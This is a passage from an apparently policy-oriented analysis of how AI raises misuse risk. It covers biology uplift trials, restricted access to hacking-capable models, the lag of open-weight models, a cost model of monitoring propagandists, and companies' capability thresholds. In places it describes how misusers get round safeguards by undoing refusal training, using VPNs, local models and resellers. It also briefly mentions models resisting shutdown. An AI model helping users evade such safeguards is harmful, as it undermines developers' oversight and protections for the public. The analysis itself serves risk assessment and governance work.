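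The UK AI Security Institute found a clear gain on a narrower task, writing laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent would have succeeded with AI, or 2.7 times as many. If half had succeeded, the figure with AI would have been 82 per cent, or 1.6 times as many.

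Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured gain in accuracy in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, although this is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

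AI also helps trained biologists. For its April 2026 system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task already in the published literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the 6 who had only the internet. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

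However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. A single failure is enough to stop the work, so reducing the number from 6.6 to 4.3 would not by itself make anyone succeed. It would leave fewer mistakes to find and correct, which matters more to someone who can recognise them.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to judge how much danger releasing Beam would add. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but it also reported that the sample was small, the result was not statistically significant and one participant was an extreme outlier. The trial therefore doesn't rule out uplift. A comparison between two models also can't show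 how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

### The laboratory trial

The best test of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

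The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and turned off the AI models' safety filters. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, the main measure of success, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

So few people succeeded that the comparison gives little information about the size of any effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and calculated that with so few, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

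Other measures favoured AI slightly. Participants with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and on one basic task they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the measure they had registered in advance.

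A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had also given a practical biology task to about ten people with no laboratory experience. It found a possible benefit from AI, but the result was not statistically significant.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan | No significant difference | *p* = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD biologists, 50 students | Written planning tasks | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 | Not significant |
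| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people per group | Acquisition plan | 2.53 times the control result | Very small groups |
| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 |
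| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 PhD-level biologists with the new model, 6 without AI | Virology protocol | Significantly better with AI, but no complete protocol | Small groups |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 139 people in the biological part | Attack plan | No material uplift | Strict rule for counting uplift |
| Reflection, November 2026 | A small group of novices | Virus reconstruction plan | No material uplift from either of two models | Not significant; no internet-only group |

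*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study. The 4.16 in the table describes how often people answered questions correctly, and the 4.7 describes the odds of writing feasible instructions. Neither measures how many more people could make a weapon.

### Why gains shrink in the laboratory

A model can do most of a written task by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, however, the user has to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help.

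A novice can spend a week following a wrong suggestion from an AI that an expert might reject at once. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Watching someone perform a manual task may teach it better than reading a description.

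But lack of manual skill doesn't explain all the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the one task on which people with AI had done slightly worse than people without it. The task began with planning on a computer, and the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got that part right. Only 12 finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

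According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a plan in their last attempt that could have worked. Counting only them raises the success rate in the practical part from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, so a failure that looked like poor laboratory skill could have started with that advice.

This doesn't prove that better advice would have doubled the number of successes. The 29 people with workable plans may also have been more careful in the laboratory than the others. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose badly would still have failed with a correct plan. Still, the finding weakens the argument that the trial revealed a fixed barrier of manual skill, because some failures came from errors that a newer model might avoid.

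AI doesn't always improve written plans much either, as the RAND and Amazon trials show. It helped most when a task had a definite answer or a recognised procedure. It helped less when people had to plan a whole attack and experts judged whether the plan would work, which depends on decisions about people, money and secrecy as well as biology. The control groups also had the internet, and a model adds little where a search already finds what people need.

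### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and most used models from before that month. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices often leave out information an expert would include.

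The trial's estimate of a 1.4-fold gain therefore probably understates how much current models would help the same people. It is hard to say by how much, because no published trial has yet repeated the experiment with models from late 2026, and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The 6.6 per cent completion rate in the group without AI will go out of date more slowly, because it does not depend on any model. It shows how hard the work was for people with a good laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

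Tests by AI companies give some idea of the progress in planning. In June 2026 Anthropic had five teams use Claude Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an expert AI user. Every plan had critical gaps, but the participants reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work.

The same model did better in a defensive exercise on protecting crops from disease. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with an AI expert. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the teams wrote them in 16 hours.

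There was no group without AI, and six teams are too few for a firm comparison. But the result suggests that a model can supply specialist knowledge to people who already have scientific training, which is different from teaching a novice to work in a laboratory. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

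Small expert panels also make the reassuring findings less certain. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that the conclusion depended mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. A model may look weak because its testers are not very good at getting useful work from it.

### Experience and organisation

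Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that information and materials are not enough to make a biological weapon. Much of what scientists need is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Experienced teams also share knowledge that no single member has. In her account, poor management and secrecy hindered even well-funded state programmes, partly because they kept scientists from learning from one another.

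The best-known attempt to make biological weapons outside government was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The group had a great deal of money, members with scientific training and several years to work, yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum for a 2011 history published by the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the group's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them. An AI model might have given Aum's scientists better advice, but it could not have made the leaders listen or removed the need to hide the work from neighbours and police. One group's failure is also limited evidence of what others could do, and Aum killed people with a chemical weapon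 despite being badly run.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that the argument treats very different skills as one barrier. They work at SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and draw on their own laboratory experience. They accept that expert judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed, takes years to acquire. But they think a beginner can learn basic manual skills in weeks and recognise common problems within months. They note that thousands of students, including teenagers, learn laboratory work every year.

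Unlike most students, though, a secret attacker may not have a teacher. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had none. They did much better than expected on one task that supposedly required a lot of tacit knowledge, which supports Jia and colleagues. Few completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that learning the separate skills is easier than combining them. Even those who succeeded did the tasks separately, in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked and set up.

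AI may now be able to do part of the teacher's job. AISI reports that the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that included a photograph from the laboratory. A beginner who can't describe a problem can now show the model a photograph of it. This makes practice more useful, because the beginner can find out what went wrong before trying again, but it doesn't replace manual skill.

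AISI also says, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may also have been more determined, which could have helped them anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier users of AI did not do significantly better on the one task with enough data to check.

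The benefit of AI coaching probably depends on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a lone attacker can get information and help with problems but is still limited by expertise and practical work. A group can make more use of the same advice by dividing that work among people with different skills. States may gain less relative to their existing abilities because they already have experts, but a small improvement could still matter more to them because they have the staff and equipment to use it.

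Forecasters also expect practical skill to be only one of several limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. No one can check these judgements against a record of similar events, but they suggest that the forecasters expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain in skill.

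### Control of materials

Some of those obstacles concern access to materials, which even perfect instructions don't provide. Hong and colleagues gave their participants equipment and ingredients, and the written trials asked people only to plan how they would get them. None of the trials in the table tested whether someone could obtain restricted material.

Screening DNA orders is one way to control this access. Scientists routinely buy custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can stop someone who has excellent instructions, so it remains useful as AI models improve. It offers less protection against insiders, whose jobs may already give them access to controlled materials and let them pass identity checks.

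The legal basis for DNA screening in the United States is weak. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in federal rules (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). She was commenting on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology research that worried Anthropic. The company blocked the chats voluntarily, and Gounder wrote that no legal guardrails protected against potentially harmful use.

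The five cases also involved trained scientists, but the published laboratory trials have tested only novices. A trained scientist needs less coaching and may already have a laboratory, so the obstacles that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' participants would matter less. A trial with biology graduates could use the same harmless tasks to show whether AI helps more when the user can already do the practical work.

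### When the weapon can spread by itself

For most weapons, an attacker who has made the harmful material must still release it in a way that exposes people, and can fail at this step after succeeding at everything else. Just as propaganda needs an audience, a chemical weapon, or a biological one that does not spread between people, harms a number of victims that depends on how many people the attacker can reach.

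A contagious agent is different because infected people can pass it on. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If *R* stays below 1, an outbreak dies out, and its expected total size is

total infections = initial infections ÷ (1 − *R*)

If each infected person infects 0.5 others on average (*R* = 0.5), for example, an outbreak that starts with 100 infections would end with about 200, so the number of people first infected still determines the scale. If *R* is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last until people change their behaviour, health authorities intervene or too few susceptible people remain. The final number then depends much more on how society responds than on how many people the attacker reached.

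Contagious weapons are therefore an important exception to the claim that distribution limits misuse. A propagandist has to keep finding readers, and a fraudster has to find each new victim and collect the money. An epidemic would grow without further effort from the person who started it, and the harm would not depend on a payment that a bank could reverse. Distribution may limit the harm from most biological weapons, but it would be unsafe to assume that it always will.

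An attacker would still need the knowledge, practical skill and materials to produce a dangerous agent, and a reason to use it. Most governments and political groups want to harm a particular enemy, and an epidemic could just as easily kill their own supporters. That risk probably deters many of those with the most resources. It would be less likely to deter a group like Aum, which expected the end of the world.

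Defences after an attack also matter more for biological weapons than for other weapons. Early detection, vaccines and isolation of the sick can bring *R* below 1, whether or not the attacker used AI. But these measures take time to organise, and people keep infecting one another in the meantime, so the later a health service notices an epidemic, the larger the problem it faces.

One successful biological attack could do so much harm that even a small change in a very small probability matters, and uplift trials cannot measure such a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously tried to start an epidemic and each had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success would be about 0.1 per cent a year. If AI raised each person's chance tenfold, that would rise to about 1 per cent a year. A trial in which 153 volunteers attempted something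 equally difficult would miss the increase, because almost certainly all of them would fail with or without AI.

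## Who can get the models that misuse requires

Some of the biology trials gave participants models with their safety filters turned off, and AISI tested hacking models without the safeguards that apply to the public. Outside a laboratory, a misuser has to get hold of a capable model first. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can make this harder by delaying the release, charging for use, checking who its customers are, training the model to refuse some requests, and watching for misuse and banning the people responsible.

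A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that make it work, permanently gives up most of these controls. Refusal training remains in the files, but users can often undo it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* How much access limits misuse therefore depends on whether the misuser needs a better model than the best one available to download.

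### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it kept the model off general sale because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The project began with roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

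On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. This time anyone could buy access, but safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

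Anthropic presumably had no quick and reliable way to tell which customers were American, so an order about foreigners led it to suspend access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The Chinese company Z.ai held back its GLM-5.3 model for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners access. It then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

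The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a reasonable objection to Glasswing, because a list of about 200 organisations cannot include every volunteer project that other software relies on, and volunteers often have the fewest resources for finding flaws in other ways.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

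Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days before its weights came out a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

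The gap in hacking is wider. Lee and Barry (2026) estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Skill | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
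| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |

A model can be close to the frontier overall and far from it on a particular dangerous task. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it produced the most serious type of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached 28.5.

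Averages can also hide a rare success. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in 1 of its 10 attempts, a few months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 10 attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker could keep trying if failed attempts went unnoticed, as they did in this test, which had no defenders.

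Price does little to limit who can use these models. AISI estimated that a long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Price matters more when a model competes with very cheap labour, as in scam compounds where trafficked workers cost less than paid access to a model.

### The adaptation buffer

The lag between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, also called the adaptation buffer, gives defenders time to prepare. Restricting a model can give defenders more of this period to themselves, but the buffer ends when someone publishes a comparable model, whatever the first developer does.

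Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended around 28 August. If the two models are comparable, the buffer between them lasted about 143 days. Glasswing's first partners had access for all of that time, but the organisations that joined on 2 June had about 87 days. The public had about 60 days with Fable 5, excluding the time lost to the government's order, and the model's safeguards may have blocked some defensive work.

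Sources disagree about whether the models are comparable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, and that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had good reason to show that its warning in April was justified. Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests a longer buffer, because counting back that far from late August gives late January to late February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

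In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it was behind the results of the leading closed models.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That is right if the aim is to keep the capability from attackers permanently, but a five-month delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it well. However, that may be far too little time to repair the flaws they find. If none of the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing had found by June had been fixed, maintainers would have needed to repair about 115 a day to finish by 28 August, and users would then have had to install the fixes.

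### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Developers can also try to make misuse more expensive by monitoring users and banning offenders. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much this would cost a propagandist who wants many short social media posts.

Musser estimated from reports about Russian troll farms that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour by hand, at an average cost of 44 cents a post. With a language model, a worker reviews drafts instead, perhaps 2 to 10 times as fast as writing them. On average, this becomes cheaper than writing by hand once a quarter of the drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, a propagandist saves more than $3 million over 10 million posts.

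Monitoring reduces that saving. Musser assumed that each ban would take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. If the only alternative is writing by hand, good monitoring could add about $1 million to $3.5 million to the cost of 10 million posts before the propagandist would give up on AI.

An unmonitored open-weight model changes the result. The propagandist will stay with the monitored model only if

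*P* × *λ* < *c* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂

*P* is the cost of a ban, *λ* is the chance that a draft leads to one, and *c* is the cost of producing and reviewing a draft. The share of usable drafts is *p*₁ for the monitored model and *p*₂ for the open one. The left side is the cost of monitoring per draft, and the right side is the saving from using the better model.

Musser's assumptions imply that *c* is about 10 cents on average. If half of the monitored model's drafts are usable and the open model is 90 per cent as good, then 45 per cent of the open model's drafts are usable, and the right side is about 1.1 cents. Ten million usable posts require 20 million drafts from the monitored model, so monitoring can add at most about $220,000 to the propagandist's costs before they switch to the open model. This agrees with Musser's figure of under $250,000. Catching about 1 draft in 500 is enough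 to reach that maximum, so better detection would not raise the propagandist's costs further.

Some of these assumptions now make monitoring look more effective than it is. The best open-weight models have improved and are probably as useful as closed ones for writing short posts. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, the right side is zero and any monitoring gives the propagandist a reason to leave the closed model. Newer models may also need less human review. If software could choose the usable drafts, and *c* fell to the roughly 1 cent Musser allowed for running the model, the maximum would fall from $220,000 to about $22,000.

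Other assumptions make monitoring look less effective. The basic comparison ignores the cost of setting up an open-weight model, which could matter to a small group without technical staff. It also counts only the time needed to replace a banned account, but a ban can lead investigators to the operation's websites and social media profiles, and losing those would cost far more than $6.84. A higher penalty would give someone who is willing to switch to an open-weight model a reason to do so sooner, but it would not raise the most that monitoring can cost them.

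Musser modelled only the cost of content, and noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. So even perfect control over language models might not affect a propagandist's largest expense.

### Why banned users keep coming back

OpenAI was still catching propagandists linked to China, Russia and Iran using ChatGPT in 2026, although the cost model predicts that many would have stopped by then. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in those countries, but some operators use VPNs to hide where they are, so country restrictions evidently do not keep determined users out.

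Refusals have a similar weakness. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the refusal delayed it much. The user's later return to ChatGPT mattered more, because it exposed the campaign to investigators.

Operators can also use an open-weight model on their own computers for work that a company would refuse, and ChatGPT for tasks that look like ordinary office work. Those who move entirely to local models disappear from OpenAI's reports, so bans could fall because misuse has declined or because it has moved to local models.

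Attackers also pay for access to closed models, as the NCSC's finding about illegal resellers shows. People seldom pay for something illegal when a free product is just as good, so closed models probably still give these attackers better results or less trouble.

Even a small obstacle can prevent much casual misuse. ElevenLabs' one-dollar fee seems to have stopped people with little commitment in India, and someone who wants to make a cruel joke may not bother to pay it or find another tool. The same obstacle may do little against an organised campaign, because a state-backed team can do either.

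### Which harms need the best models

Much misuse requires only models well below the frontier. Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated how much computing power small models would need to produce material like that in past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all the cases.

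Puri measured computing power and did not measure whether the campaigns would succeed. He accepts that nobody has fully proved such small models are good enough, and that developers may tune models to score well on benchmarks without making them more useful. But he cites experiments in which small open-weight models were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and in which people could identify fake images and voices only about 60 per cent of the time. For content like this, keeping the best model away from a misuser would probably change little.

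Puri found that legitimate uses, such as training recommendation systems and predicting protein structures, often need more computing power than these campaigns. A hardware restriction tight enough to stop a propagandist would therefore also stop many researchers and businesses.

In hacking, how strong a model an attacker needs depends on the target. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw exploited old weaknesses, for which an open-weight model can be good enough. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could also do at least one more advanced task, producing working exploits for about $1,000 each in tests. Restricting the strongest models matters more for well-defended networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against AISI's hardest test network, but both of the GPT-6 models that followed it succeeded. An attacker with a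 model several months behind the frontier may therefore be unable to do what the newest one does reliably.

Open-weight models already provide much of the biology advice that closed models might refuse to give. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. The non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and the model refused none of the tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

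By December 2026 anyone could download a model that scored much higher on general benchmarks than the mid-2025 models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Lack of access to advice as good as the participants received is therefore unlikely to be what stops a novice now, although those benchmarks don't measure how well a model coaches someone through laboratory work. Restrictions on the newest models could still matter for trained scientists, who can use more advanced help and may already have the equipment.

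The number of harms that require a frontier model also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. If hacking followed the same pattern, a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability could run on a home computer by April 2027. It may take longer, because open-weight models have lagged further behind in hacking than in general ability.

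## What capability thresholds measure and what they leave out

AI companies decide which models to restrict mainly by testing what the models can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Companies first set these thresholds in their own policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, those policies then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If distribution limits a harm more than skill does, a rule based on skill may restrict models that would do little damage and miss others that would do a lot.

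### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each danger it tracks, OpenAI describes how a model could lead to such harm and picks a level of ability that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. A model rated High would significantly increase an existing risk, and one rated Critical could create a kind of threat with no real precedent.

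Before a release, OpenAI estimates how much a determined misuser could get out of a model by running automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software available. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts, and then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI cannot release a model that crosses the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model that crosses the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. The group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee.

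The rating depends on judgement as well as scores. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Although a model's skill triggers the safeguards, many of them limit access to that skill without reducing it. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists refusals, monitoring that catches misusers before they do too much damage, and restricting a model to trusted users.

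The tests measure only part of what the threshold covers. OpenAI's biology tests, for instance, cover the knowledge needed at every stage from the first idea to the release of a weapon. A high score shows that the model can answer questions about those stages, but not that a user could obtain the materials or do the laboratory work, where the gains in uplift trials shrank. OpenAI did consider such obstacles for nuclear weapons, which it stopped tracking closely in 2025. It mentioned that fissile material and specialised equipment are difficult to get, and that outsiders cannot fully study a largely classified subject.

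### What the three companies track

The three leading American developers agree about biological weapons and differ on almost everything else.

| Harm | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a new one, or does all the work itself | One threshold for helping people with basic training, another for replacing scarce experts on new weapons | A level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
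| Cyberattack | High and Critical | None | A level for cyber misuse |
| Political persuasion | Removed in 2025 | None | An exploratory level for harmful manipulation |
| Fraud | None | None | No separate level |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the catastrophic risks that the company considers most important, and leaves others to its rules for users. It has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic has still held models back because of their hacking ability, including Claude Mythos Preview. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company delayed its latest model by six weeks at the end of November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. A company can therefore be stricter than its written policy requires, but outsiders can't hold it to an unwritten threshold.

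Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. In its first policy, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to do the latter. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

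Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the broadest coverage of the four harms. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the April 2026 version, calls it an improvement but calls its governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and DeepMind added it

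OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, rated models on persuasion. The company removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also said that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from, and that it would continue to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations.

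OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but the definition of severe harm makes it hard for persuasion to qualify. A manipulated election could change a country's government without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the models are. OpenAI's preference for society-wide solutions resembles the argument that it is better to intervene in distribution, since content labels and takedowns both apply after a model has written something.

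The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for society to respond did not excuse OpenAI from acting. He cited the old definition of Critical persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He is right about that extreme case. Such a model would not need a large audience, because it could start with a general or a bank's chief executive. Nothing measured so far comes close. The largest effects in the persuasion experiments were about 20 percentage points on policy questions, and they faded within months. But OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for dangers it studies without setting a threshold. Adding persuasion to that list would have taken little effort and given earlier warning if the effects grew.

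Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and added a level for harmful manipulation. The level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). DeepMind argued that as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory.

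Like most research on AI persuasion, DeepMind's method relies on forced exposure, meaning that participants don't choose whether to talk to the model. It records their attitudes and randomly assigns them to a non-AI source, a model told to steer them, or a model given no such explicit instruction. It then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. This shows how well the model changes minds and how often it tries manipulative tactics without being told to. But because exposure is forced, a model could reach the capability threshold even if hardly anyone outside the study would talk to it.

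OpenAI also has obligations concerning persuasion again, now through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit the Code and Californian law.

### The first Critical rating

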